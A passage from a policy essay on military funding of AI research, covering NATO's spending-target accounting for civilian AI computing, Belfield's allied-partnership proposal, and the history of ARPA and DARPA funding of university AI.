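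On the conditional view, a project's outcome depends more on its contract, the people who manage it and its legal purpose than on which ministry pays for it. The same defense ministry can fund both open university research and secret weapons. The US has long relied on this distinction, most clearly in a 1985 presidential directive that keeps unclassified fundamental research as free of restrictions as possible.

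A system's purpose can have legal consequences even when the contract doesn't mention it. Csernatoni notes that the EU's AI Act exempts national-security uses. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so a civilian chatbot could still be covered by the act if a defense ministry had paid for it, and a surveillance system funded by an interior ministry could be exempt.

CESAER has proposed placing each project on a scale of "defence-proximity", based on the nature of the research, its context and the partners involved. Projects with little connection to defense would stay fully open, and restrictions would increase as the work came closer to military use. Where possible, funders would also tell researchers before they applied whether a project was likely to fall under export controls.

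The Guild, another university association, prefers to use technical maturity as the criterion. According to ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026), it wants minimal restrictions on early research and would direct dual-use funding mainly toward technology closer to use. CESAER objects that maturity does not measure military relevance, which seems right for AI. A popular chatbot is a mature product with no particular military purpose, while even an early experiment in automated targeting is plainly military.

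An EU expert report, *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, supports dual-use research but recommends ethics and safety committees at the institutions that do it. Its guiding principle is "as open as possible, as secure as necessary". How open the research can be under that principle depends on who decides how much security is necessary.

Opponents reply, with good reason, that the payer usually writes the terms and can rewrite them. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse, and its dispute with Anthropic began over limits the company had set. A promise in a one-year grant gives little protection if the ministry can drop it at renewal. A law, or a civilian agency with its own budget, gives more. CESAER, which does not rely on terms alone either, wants civilian and defense programs to remain separate. Projects would move from the civilian program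 to the defense one as they get closer to military use, so the payer would change along with the rules.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's proposal is one of the more detailed attempts to set terms for a government-backed frontier project. The US government, its allies and leading AI companies would jointly build the computing centers and train the models. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter program as a model to CERN, the European physics laboratory to which people often compare such plans, because frontier AI is too sensitive to share with rivals. Allies that joined the F-35 program contributed different amounts, which affected how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft.

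Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a project run by one government. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. A single government does better on security, and private companies do best on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and Belfield says experts have reached no consensus.

The terms are fairly specific:

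- The partners would start with a pilot, then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation of chips and models.
- They would assess the risks before each training run and test the model before releasing it.
- Members would use the model through a central service, or license organizations to run copies under monitoring.
- Whistleblower protection, along with oversight by Congress and the courts, would limit the damage from secrecy.

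Belfield does not say which ministry should pay. The expected benefits come mainly from having several partners. For instance, a government that needs its allies' support and its companies' cooperation can't easily plan a surprise attack, and rivals would know this. The partners could also give rivals edited safety results to reassure them.

The weak point is the allies' lack of power. The US would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could leave if they disagreed. But the computing centers would be in the US, so an ally that left would lose access to machines it had helped to buy. The American export order of June 2026 gave allies reason to want more than consultation.

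The partnership might also have several of the drawbacks that opponents associate with defense budgets. US security agencies would protect the sites and vet the staff, whichever ministry paid. In a later stage, chipmakers might sell their best products only to the partnership, and private developers would join it. Belfield acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one.

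The financial argument for sharing costs has held up less well, at least in the US. In 2024 Belfield expected the largest computing centers to strain even the richest companies and perhaps to require a state. Anthropic alone has since contracted for computing on that scale, but that doesn't address Belfield's concern that a private company would be making decisions on behalf of everyone else.

### Where the three positions part

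Supporters, opponents and holders of the conditional view disagree on six points that evidence could help to settle:

- **Counting.** Supporters expect the NATO pledge to produce new money for AI, while opponents expect relabelling. On the conditional view, counting a project changes little unless control of the money also moves. Flat total spending would count against supporters, and a clear rise against opponents. A civilian project that lost its independence merely because a government counted it would be a problem for the conditional view.
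- **Civilian goals.** Supporters predict useful civilian products, and opponents predict drift toward military needs. The conditional view predicts that managers and selection rules make the difference. Defense programs that kept civilian goals through several renewals would weaken the opponents' case. Programs that drifted despite strong protections would weaken the conditional view, and a long record of few civilian products would hurt supporters.
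- **Publication.** Supporters need most results to remain available to civilians. Opponents think secrecy will spread to neighboring work, and the conditional view holds that clear contracts can prevent this. Years of open publication with defense money would count against opponents. If funders often classified work after promising openness, both of the other positions would be in trouble.
- **Export rules.** Supporters assume that companies could still sell the resulting AI abroad. Opponents expect military money to bring stricter controls, whereas the conditional view expects controls to depend on the technology and its purpose. Rules that treat identical products differently because of who funded them would count against supporters and the conditional view. Identical treatment would count against opponents.
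- **Safety.** Supporters of a national lead can argue that it would leave more time for testing, while opponents expect pressure to drop safeguards. The conditional view predicts that developers can keep their use restrictions if the contract protects them. Rushed testing would undermine the first claim, and a ministry that overrode a firm contract would undermine the third. A developer that took substantial defense money and kept its limits through a serious dispute would be evidence against opponents.
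- **Oversight.** Supporters trust existing defense committees and auditors to supervise the work. Opponents expect secrecy and military priorities to get in the way, and the conditional view looks to the overseers' legal powers. Serious failures that defense auditors missed would count against supporters, and a good record of catching them against opponents. If overseers with strong powers on paper rarely used them, the conditional view would need to explain why.

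## What counts toward NATO spending targets

A government that wants its civilian AI spending to count toward NATO's spending pledge must first decide which of the pledge's two tiers to claim it under. NATO's members made the pledge at their June 2025 summit in The Hague. The core tier requires each member to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on defense, under a common definition that dates from the 1960s. The broader tier can add up to 1.5% of GDP. The allies will review progress in 2029.

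The target sets a minimum for core spending ("at least") and a maximum for the broader tier ("up to"). Every extra euro of core spending therefore counts toward the 5%, but once an ally has filled the broader tier, further civilian projects there do not.

### What the core tier accepts

NATO counts payments that a national government makes "specifically to meet the needs" of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance as a whole. Whether a payment counts therefore depends more on who benefits than on which ministry pays. If a defense ministry bought computing time for schools, the cost should not count, but if an innovation ministry bought computing time for the army, the cost probably should.

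NATO counts only spending by national governments and excludes spending by regional and local authorities, so Germany or Canada could not count a supercomputer that Bavaria or Quebec paid for. The EU's share of the cost of its AI Factories also seems to be excluded.

Research and development spending counts, including spending on projects that never lead to usable equipment. An army could therefore report the full expense of training a model to translate intercepted messages, even if the model proved useless.

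Most frontier AI would fall under a stricter rule for activities that serve both civilians and the military. NATO counts only the military component of these activities, and only if the government can account for it or estimate it. NATO's examples include airfields, weather services, and research and development. If hospitals, companies and soldiers all used the same language model, only the military share of its funding would count.

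NATO's public definition gives no method for estimating the military share, and the cost of a model used by both civilians and soldiers is hard to divide. Suppose training the model costs €500 million and soldiers send 2% of the queries. By usage, the military share is €10 million. A defense ministry could claim much more by arguing that the army needed the whole model to get any answers.

NATO checks core spending against what governments later report. In March 2026, *NATO nations bring defence spending to record high, breaking reliance on US* (The Brussels Times, 2026) said that every ally had reported reaching the old target of 2% of GDP. By July, revised data for the same year put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), a survey by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

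The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* listed Albania, Spain, Portugal, Canada and Belgium at exactly 2%. When five governments hit a target that precisely, some of them have probably adjusted their budgets or their bookkeeping to reach it. The July revision lowered Albania's figure to 1.48%. This shows that NATO can catch spending that did not happen, but it is much weaker evidence that NATO would catch an inflated estimate of the army's share of a computer.

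Even after a year's defense spending is final, its share of GDP depends on how it is counted. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Defensie en DMF*, by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), put the country's 2025 defense spending at 2.22% of GDP. NATO's method gives 2.59%, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Geannoteerde Agenda bijeenkomst NAVO-ministers van Defensie 18 juni 2026* (2026), a letter from the Dutch defense minister to parliament. The difference is more than €4 billion.

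### The broader tier has purposes but no accounting rules

Whether the broader tier has a definition is disputed. In April 2026 a British minister told Parliament that NATO "has already agreed the definition". The minister then quoted the summit declaration's list of purposes, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026). That list opens with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so it does not exclude any other purpose.

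In *Bang for the Buck?*, a brief for the Institute for Security and Development Policy, a Swedish research institute, Gunnarsson writes that the tier "has no agreed accounting definition" and argues that the 5% figure therefore adds a measured quantity to an unmeasured one. This describes the tier better than a list of purposes does. An official can learn from such a list that innovation is welcome, but not whether a university's AI cluster counts as innovation or how much of the cost to report.

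The UK Treasury said in June 2025 that NATO's reporting guidelines covered energy security, telecommunications, infrastructure, industrial capacity and innovation (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, 2025). Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025), a German news report, found that a four-page NATO document on the subject left the definition vague.

The public has even less information. When a member of Parliament asked the Treasury to publish the guidance, the reply pointed to NATO's website (Parallel Parliament, *Defence and National Security*, 2025). The website now describes the tier in one sentence.

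Outsiders can't check the claims either, because NATO's published spending figures leave out the broader 1.5% tier, as ICDS notes. However, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), the alliance expected in July 2026 that 17 allies would meet the 1.5% guideline that year and only five would meet the 3.5% guideline.

Those 17 would reach a 2035 target nine years early, most likely because most of them were already spending the money when they made the pledge. At the time of the summit, before any ally had reported under the new category, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the United States was "no doubt" already close to 1.5%, according to Janes, a defense publisher.

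To calculate the Netherlands' figure, the justice ministry coordinated a search of every department's budget for spending that fitted NATO's description. The total was €17.45 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. Examples in the Ministerie van Defensie letter include police, customs, diplomacy, strategic stockpiles, healthcare and disaster relief.

This is a clear example of defense-counted spending. The police remain separate from the army, and the letter does not present the total as new money. The total may still be a fair account of what the Netherlands spends on its security, but a country can come within a tenth of a percentage point of the ceiling this way without any new spending.

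### One cluster, counted several ways

Suppose a government builds a €1 billion AI computing cluster and reserves 20% of it for the armed forces under a written agreement. Universities and companies use the rest.

In the core tier, the government could claim about €200 million, because the agreement documents the military share. If it paid for construction over four years, it would report about €50 million a year, since NATO counts payments in the year a government makes them. The military section's share of the cost would be higher if it needed guards and a separate network, and the government would have reason to claim less if the army left half of its machines idle.

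The government could report the other €800 million in the broader tier as innovation or infrastructure. If it claimed none of the money as core defence spending, it could try to report the whole €1 billion in the broader tier.

A strict rule against relabelling would give a different answer. The best-known version is in *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025), by three fellows of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It would count only genuine improvements for dual use. For instance, a government could claim the cost of strengthening civilian infrastructure to carry heavy armor, but not the entire cost of a new high-speed railway.

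Under that rule, the result depends on what the government would have built anyway. The table shows the most that each approach seems to allow, assuming that the government first claims all it can in the core tier and that a secure room and network for the army would cost €30 million.

| What the government does | Core tier | Broader tier | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds €200 million of military capacity to a planned €800 million civilian cluster | €200 million | €800 million | €200 million |
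| Gives the army 20% of a €1 billion cluster that it had already planned for civilians | €200 million | €800 million | €30 million |
| Builds the planned civilian cluster with no military share | Nothing | €1 billion | Nothing |
| Lets the army take over the planned cluster in a crisis | Disputed, perhaps €50 million | €950 million | Cost of preparing for the takeover |

The second row counts against the view that the core tier is the honest one. The government gets €200 million of credit for €30 million of changes because NATO's definition does not require spending to be new. The army does benefit, but civilian researchers lose a fifth of their machines as a result.

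Henningsmoen's Canadian proposal (the crisis row) fits the core rules badly because the military would use none of the cluster on most days and all of it on a few. One approach is to count expected use. If the army has a 5% chance of needing the whole cluster in any year, 5% of the cost, or €50 million, would count. But AI chips go out of date in about five years, and at those odds there is a 77% chance that the military would never use a given set of chips.

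NATO counts war reserves, which it defines as finished military equipment and supplies for direct use by the armed forces. A defense ministry might argue that the whole cluster is a reserve, like ammunition in a depot, but a cluster that students use every day fits that definition poorly.

Whether spending counts also depends on the kind of crisis it addresses. Henningsmoen suggests that the cluster could also support allies, United Nations peacekeeping and disaster response abroad. NATO's core definition includes peacekeeping and humanitarian operations but excludes civil defense. Flood forecasting might therefore count if it supported a relief mission in Bangladesh, but it would not count if it were done for Manitoba.

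### What the rules reward

Allies have a harder time finding spending that counts toward the core defense target than spending that counts toward the broader one. ICDS found that most allies would spend between 2% and 3% of GDP on core defense in 2026, well short of the 3.5% target. A finance ministry under pressure from Washington therefore has a reason to look for parts of its existing projects that it can count as military. To count part of an AI cluster, it would want a signed agreement, machines reserved for the military, and a record of military use.

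Opponents of defense funding worry that civilian AI projects will drift toward military work. NATO's definition of defense spending does not require secrecy, restrictions on foreign users or control by a defense ministry. But it gives officials a reason to claim on paper that a civilian project has a military role, and the easiest way to defend that claim is to give the project actual military work.

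Unlike the core tier, the broader 1.5% tier can include a civilian computing cluster with no military role, but counting it gives its researchers no extra money. In countries that have already reached 1.5%, approving a new cluster would not bring the government any closer to the target.

This is a problem for supporters who hope the broader tier will pay for civilian AI, because the tier puts little pressure on governments to spend more if they can fill it from existing budgets. The other 15 allies have more reason to start new projects, though they can search their budgets first, as the Dutch did. The label might also help a minister persuade a skeptical cabinet to fund a civilian project, an effect that NATO's tables would not show.

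Both incentives are weak for a single cluster. €200 million is less than 0.02% of Dutch GDP, and no government would redesign a research program for that alone. The incentives would be stronger for a project the size of Leicht's.

### Spain's digital plan

Spain's April 2025 plan is the best test of how digital spending comes to count as defense spending, because the government published a detailed list of the spending. Gobierno de España's *Plan Industrial y Tecnológico para la Seguridad y la Defensa* (2025) set out €10.471 billion to raise defense spending from 1.43% of GDP in 2024 to the old 2% target in one year. The plan predates the Hague pledge, so Spain was claiming all of the money under what is now the core definition.

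The plan gives 31% of the money, €3.263 billion, to telecommunications and cybersecurity. Its summary says this will pay for cloud services, AI and quantum computing, among other things. The annex shows that much of the item is plainly military:

- €350 million for tactical radios
- €200 million for radar satellites
- €338 million to replace 18 army systems with one for managing air battles
- €159 million for the defense ministry's communications, including a supercomputing laboratory to develop cybersecurity models

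Other budget lines are harder to justify as military needs. Spain included €178 million for the civil service's cloud and network, including AI to protect them, and €18 million for laboratories working on quantum technology, connected devices and 5G security. Another €44 million went to RedIRIS, the network that links Spanish universities and research centers. These three lines total €240 million, or about 7% of the item.

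Critics who call the 31% padding therefore exaggerate. But Spain's plan to meet a military target did include a research network that serves universities, and such a network is close to the civilian computing that supporters want to fund. If NATO accepted the full €44 million, it applied its rule on mixed activities very loosely.

NATO seems to have accepted Spain's total, since Spain was not among the three countries below 2% in July 2026. NATO does not say which budget lines it accepted, so it could have rejected the university network and Spain could have made up the difference with other spending.

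The plan's headings don't reliably show what Spain is buying. A €213 million line called "data and digitalization, AI and new materials" pays for building works at military sites, including an army logistics base in Córdoba. The accountants also had to subtract €157 million of cybersecurity spending that already appeared elsewhere in the plan.

Some of the money came from civilian budgets, so the government did more than relabel existing spending as defense. It used €1.357 billion from Spain's post-pandemic recovery plan, much of which comes from the EU, and €1.681 billion from loans and repayments at the industry ministry. It said that it would not cut social or environmental spending.

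Spain defends the breadth of the plan by pointing to "hybrid" threats, such as cyberattacks, which armies alone cannot stop, and it presents civilian networks to NATO as defense. At home, it presents weapons programs as industrial policy, telling voters that 84% of its special military modernization programs could have uses in civilian industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a finance minister can use the term "dual-use" to justify either kind of spending.

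### Canada, Britain and Italy

Canada has been unusually open about its plans for the broader tier. The government's list, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) after the summit, includes airports, ports, telecommunications, emergency systems and "other dual-use investments". Mark Carney, the prime minister, said in June 2025 that railways and ports built to reach critical minerals would help to meet the pledge. Both armies and makers of car batteries need those minerals, and Canada had strong commercial reasons to build the railways anyway.

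In 2025, Canada moved its Coast Guard, a civilian and mostly unarmed service, under the defense minister. That September, a member of Parliament asked whether the Coast Guard's budget should count toward the 2% target Canada claims to have reached, given the service's lack of defense capabilities, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on National Defence (NDDN)* (2025).

NATO counts spending on coast guards only in proportion to the members who have military training and equipment, can operate under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. Moving a coast guard to another ministry does not change how many of its members meet these criteria. If a government transferred an AI cluster to the defense ministry but kept the same users, there would be a similar question about whether the spending should count.

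In November 2026, the Pentagon accused Canada of lacking a credible plan to meet NATO's spending targets, according to AsiaOne's *Canada's defence minister says his country answers to no one in Washington* (2026). The minister, David McGuinty, replied that Canada does not report to the United States. He said the government had a plan to reach 4% and would return to the 5% target in 2029 (Xinhua's *Canada does not report to U.S., says defense minister after Pentagon criticism* (2026)).

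Canada's latest budget provides for core military spending of 2.6% of GDP, according to Global News' *Canada-U.S. defence spat heightens as Pentagon prepared to 'up the ante'*. If that is the core part of McGuinty's 4%, nearly all of the remaining 1.4% must come from the broader tier. Canada would then be close to the maximum for that tier but still far short of the core defense target, where Washington's complaint is strongest.

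In Britain, the argument is about counting intelligence spending as defense. The government plans to spend 2.6% of GDP on defense from April 2027. *UK defence spending*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, notes that this includes a larger share of intelligence spending than before. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the plan in February 2025, the intelligence agencies accounted for the difference between 2.5% and 2.6%, or roughly £3 billion a year.

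Army Technology, a trade publication, called this "evasive accounting" that raised the figures without any real increase. The criticism is too broad, since the plan also includes new money and intelligence agencies do work for the armed forces. But the agencies' detailed budgets are secret, so outsiders cannot check how much of the £3 billion meets a military need. The same would apply to any AI computing the agencies bought.

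Britain forecast its spending on the broader tier before it had settled what would count. In June 2025, the government said it expected total security spending of at least 4.1% of GDP in 2027, which is 2.6% plus exactly 1.5%. Ten months later, when a member of Parliament asked what would count toward the 1.5%, the minister said that officials were "currently working through proposals".

In the best-known example, some Italian ministers suggested in 2025 that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily, across the Strait of Messina, could count toward the pledge because troops might need to cross it. The US ambassador to NATO objected to allies taking such a broad view of defense, and the Italian infrastructure ministry then said the idea was not on the agenda. Under the Atlantic Council fellows' rule, Italy could have counted only the extra cost of making the bridge strong enough for tanks.

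### Proposals to tighten the rules

The same fellows want NATO to agree on a shared list of what qualifies, common reporting standards, and tests of whether projects improve military readiness. They do not oppose civilian spending, noting that brigades depend on strong bridges and working ports and that Ukraine's army has relied on civilian systems to keep fighting.

The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge*, written before the July 2026 summit in Ankara, says the goal should be "neither unattainable nor already met". NATO's count of 17 allies suggests that about half the alliance already meets it. The article also proposes counting private companies' spending on protecting infrastructure and expanding the defense industry, and suggests that NATO consider including data centers.

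Counting private money would make the incentive problem worse. Companies own the largest AI data centers and already pay to secure them, so a government could meet part of its pledge with spending it neither voted for nor funded. The article limits the claim to protection rather than ordinary construction and running costs, but auditors would struggle to separate the two in a building where everything needs backup power and guards.

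The only AI-related innovation the article says NATO should count is "military use of artificial intelligence." If NATO adopted that wording, a civilian model would need a military user to qualify, and the broader tier would start to create the same pressure as the core tier.

In reply, the allies have mostly defended flexibility. The British Treasury said that energy, telecommunications and infrastructure are vital to national security and that it was pleased NATO recognized this. According to the fellows, some governments saw the pledge mainly as a way to satisfy President Trump and would rather not have NATO headquarters tell them what to list. The Ankara summit does not seem to have settled the matter, since Gunnarsson wrote in September 2026 that the tier still lacked an accounting definition.

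### The same cluster in Brussels and Paris

The escape clause in EU budget rules uses yet another definition, based on the international classification of government spending by function, which sorts each item by its main purpose. The clause covers extra defense spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028, and the match with NATO's 1.5% is a coincidence.

A cluster that is 80% civilian would normally be classified as research or economic affairs, so none of its cost would qualify. If the government bought the army's machines under a separate contract, their €200 million cost would probably qualify. The EU category also includes civil defense, which NATO's core tier leaves out. A government that wanted to count as much spending as possible under both sets of rules would therefore split the project and buy the army its own hardware instead of giving it a share of the cluster.

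The OECD's Frascati Manual, which sets the rules for research statistics, classifies government research by objective. If a defense ministry pays for civilian research in a field such as health or telecommunications, statisticians should record it under that field, not defense. Computing time for a start-up that only runs a chatbot for its customers would not count as research.

A government could report the same cluster to NATO as security spending and to the OECD as civilian research, and both reports would be correct. The OECD figures are therefore a better starting point for measuring whether defense money is displacing civilian research, because relabeling spending at NATO does not change them.

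### Has anyone counted civilian AI computing?

No published account lists a civilian AI cluster as part of an ally's 5%. Neither the Dutch letter's examples nor Canada's list includes one, although the terms "dual-use investments" and "telecommunications" are broad enough to cover one. The allies publish so little that this is weak evidence that none of them has counted one.

Canada's November 2025 budget included C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). The budget also placed some of its support for quantum computing under the defense industrial strategy, which shows that Ottawa is willing to connect civilian technology with defense. The AI money could easily fit the broader tier, but the article does not say that the government will report it to NATO.

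The closest confirmed case to counting civilian frontier AI as defense spending is in Spain, where the government counted the university network RedIRIS and the civil service's cloud toward NATO's old spending target. Neither is a frontier AI project, and the defense ministry did not take over either one. Spain's plan gives RedIRIS money for cybersecurity without assigning it any military task, which suggests that labeling civilian computing as defense spending does not by itself militarize it.

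## Whether military funding serves civilian research

A defense ministry that pays for research itself, rather than just having it counted as defense spending, can choose the topics and the researchers. The case for defense funding depends on the ministry using that power lightly. Its best precedent is the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency now called DARPA, which began funding computing and AI on a large scale in 1962. ARPA gave university researchers a great deal of freedom for several years, and civilians still use the results. That freedom later shrank, and the law usually blamed for this was only part of the reason.

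### How ARPA funded early AI

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, and companies such as IBM paid their own people to attend, so the field began without military money. But IBM soon lost interest. An internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing.

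The armed forces were by then paying for small projects on relaxed terms. The Air Force funded almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, through its think tank, the RAND Corporation. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957 based on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" and in return supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students.

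ARPA began funding computing research on a large scale in 1962, when it opened a computing office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. The office supported whole research groups, first at MIT and Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), then at Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

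Licklider argued that AI had military value because it would lead to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and give orders. This argument covered almost anything that helped people work with computers, so the office funded research on graphics, language, pattern recognition and automatic theorem proving. For the first 10 to 15 years, researchers such as McCarthy and Minsky could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications".

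The office chose people more than projects. "I was just deliberately trying to get the best people I could find," Licklider recalled in an interview quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. He encouraged the researchers to visit one another and brought them together at conferences. Each director customarily chose the next one, which helped the approach outlast its founder. Security rules had little effect because universities generally do not do classified work, and the AI groups took on growing numbers of students.

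Many of the civilian benefits were accidental. Email and instant messaging grew out of 1960s research on sharing expensive computers. ARPA's experimental network, ARPANET, was the forerunner of the internet, and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, later paid to extend networks to more universities. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, started with a NASA grant and later received ARPA money. It led to MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections.

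ARPA's record is better evidence for the supporters than the Apollo and Minuteman chip orders, because ARPA paid for research that had no product yet and no certain military user. But civilian agencies helped pay for several of the best-known successes, so a government that copied ARPA while underfunding its civilian science agency would be copying only part of the American system.

### The demand for military relevance

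In November 1969, the U.S. Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, is better known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. It passed during the Vietnam War, when many Americans thought the military had too much influence over university science.

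Physics Today reported in February 1970 that some campus researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Others worried that if they told the Pentagon their work was militarily useful, they would have to defend it to militant students who had heard them call it "pure".

The National Research Council blames the amendment for a swift decline in some of the military's support for basic research, but the first official count suggests that its direct effect was small. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of these were due to receive money that year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research budget. ARPA reviewed 403 projects and disqualified none.

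A few fields lost much more support. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. The Navy stopped paying for research on tooth decay after 14 years, on the grounds that most sailors did not stay long enough to benefit. The Air Force also gave up a study of migrating swans meant to prevent collisions with aircraft.

Nobody at the Pentagon had defined "direct and apparent", so a project's survival could depend on who read the file. Army headquarters reversed half of the 28 rejections its local offices had made among currently funded projects. In the Navy's general physics program, the first two levels of review rejected 5 of 200 projects, and the final decision rejected 47. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that the Pentagon was also applying the test to money from earlier years, which the law did not cover. The restriction applied only to the 1970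 budget, and the House voted that May to drop it for the next one.

ARPA interpreted the law generously. One project it kept, which GAO thought was more suitable for the NSF, would spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioral scientists at two universities. A sympathetic agency can evidently protect research that looks civilian even when the law disfavors it.

But ARPA's new managers had begun to change direction almost two years before the amendment. The agency's director told Congress that in late 1967 and early 1968, he and his deputy had reviewed every project and asked whether it would make a real difference to the military. If it would not, they wanted it "strongly oriented toward defense" where possible. The amendment added a requirement that ARPA state the military relevance of each project in writing.

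In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to examine. Funding for the main universities hardly fell, but the agency asked for more interim reports and tangible results. The researchers felt constrained, and the National Research Council judges that to some extent they were.

The second change followed a critical 1973 survey of AI by the British mathematician James Lighthill. A Pentagon panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and the agency moved money from robotics to work with a clearer mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built an early mobile robot called Shakey. Licklider had returned to lead the computing office, and by custom he would have picked his successor, but George Heilmeier, who became the agency's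 director, chose a colonel instead. According to Telepolis, the office lost its autonomy and came under pressure to serve the armed services' particular needs.

Lighthill was working for a civilian research council, so a civilian funder had lost patience with AI too. Some of the tightening would probably have happened whoever was paying, but asking for military applications in response was particular to a defense funder.

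Opponents of defense funding can cite the episode as good evidence that the funder can change the terms. It weakens the conditional view less, because ARPA's researchers had no written protection. They relied on sympathetic managers and an informal custom about succession, both of which disappeared within about a decade.

The Mansfield Amendment also complicates the case for keeping military and civilian budgets apart. It was supposed to reduce the military's role in science, but it made the research that stayed in the defense budget more military. Separation helps civilian science only if the money moves to civilian agencies too. GAO noted that the NSF's 1971 budget request had been increased so that the agency could take over good projects that the Pentagon dropped.

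### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The program was meant to advance machine intelligence and fast computers, train more researchers, and move university ideas into the defense industry. DARPA organized the work around three military products: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defense firms.

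The program greatly increased federal spending on AI. The table regroups the National Research Council's figures to separate Strategic Computing from everything else.

| Federal AI research, $ millions | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, Pentagon | 32.1 | 51 |
| Basic research, civilian agencies | 12 | 35 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing (all applied) | 49 | 115 |
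| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

The program shifted AI spending toward applications, which is the usual complaint about it. Applied work rose from 58% of the total to 69%. But spending on basic research nearly doubled over the same years, so the applied money did not replace it. Civilian agencies increased their basic research fastest, which again made the field less dependent on the Pentagon.

Contractors on Strategic Computing's main projects struggled to meet their targets because the AI did not work well enough or was hard to fit into larger systems. The program also attracted private investors, many of whom backed makers of LISP machines, expensive computers built to run the main AI programming language. Sun Microsystems and others then brought out general-purpose workstations, which improved so quickly that the LISP machine market collapsed.

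AI research did pay off commercially in the 1990s, mostly inside larger software systems. A 1999 history by the National Research Council traces many of those advances to work that DARPA had funded in the 1960s and 1970s, before Strategic Computing. That favors the looser style of funding, although the comparison is not quite fair, because by 1999 the early research had had 30 years to be put to use and the later research about 10.

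The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with frontier developers resemble Strategic Computing more than they resemble Licklider's program, since both the agreements and Strategic Computing paid companies to build things for military users. But unlike most makers of LISP machines, today's developers already have huge civilian markets and can carry on if a military prototype fails.

### The universities' falling share

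Computer scientists complained again in the early 2000s, saying DARPA was cutting university research, classifying more of its work, restricting participation by non-citizens, and deciding every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project. That is little time for fundamental research to show results.

The dispute over DARPA's funding of university computer science at first rested on little more than anecdotes. Then the Senate Armed Services Committee asked DARPA for data, which appear in the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a hearing on the dispute. DARPA's spending on computer science rose slightly, from $546 million in fiscal year 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the universities' share fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% of the total to 21%.

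DARPA gave the senators five reasons, which Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, lists for the Computing Research Association, a body that represents university departments:

- Its high-performance computing program had moved from research to building supercomputers.
- It was doing much less unclassified research on information security.
- Congress had ended a set of programs linked to Total Information Awareness, a controversial data-mining project, which cost universities $11 million to $12 million a year.
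- Its research on intelligent software had matured and was now at the stage of integration.
- Classified computer science had grown, and universities received none of that money.

Congress was responsible for only one of these causes, which accounted for about an eighth of the $91 million fall. The others were mostly DARPA's own choices. The effect could be abrupt, as when universities' funding for unclassified security research dropped from $20 million to $4 million in three years. The claim that intelligent software had moved beyond the research stage looks weak in hindsight, because the methods behind today's language models had yet to be developed.

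At the hearing, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, gave a somewhat different defense, saying that the agency now favored multidisciplinary work, so computer scientists might be getting money under other headings. He also complained of "hand-wringing" by people who offered few ideas about what DARPA should fund. The committee's staff agreed that DARPA's changing budget categories made trends hard to follow. But separate data from the universities showed that DARPA's share of funding for leading computer science departments had roughly halved between 1999 and 2004.

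Applications to the NSF, a civilian agency, for computing research doubled in four years, and a much smaller proportion succeeded. The committee's staff thought DARPA's withdrawal might have contributed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the department no longer seemed seriously involved in the long-term research on which the military's advantage in computing depended.

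DARPA's computer science budget had been steady, averaging $578 million a year over 13 years after adjusting for inflation, according to the Computing Research Association's policy blog (CRA). University researchers still lost over two-fifths of their funding from it in three years, a loss that a promise to protect the total budget would not have prevented.

### Could it happen again?

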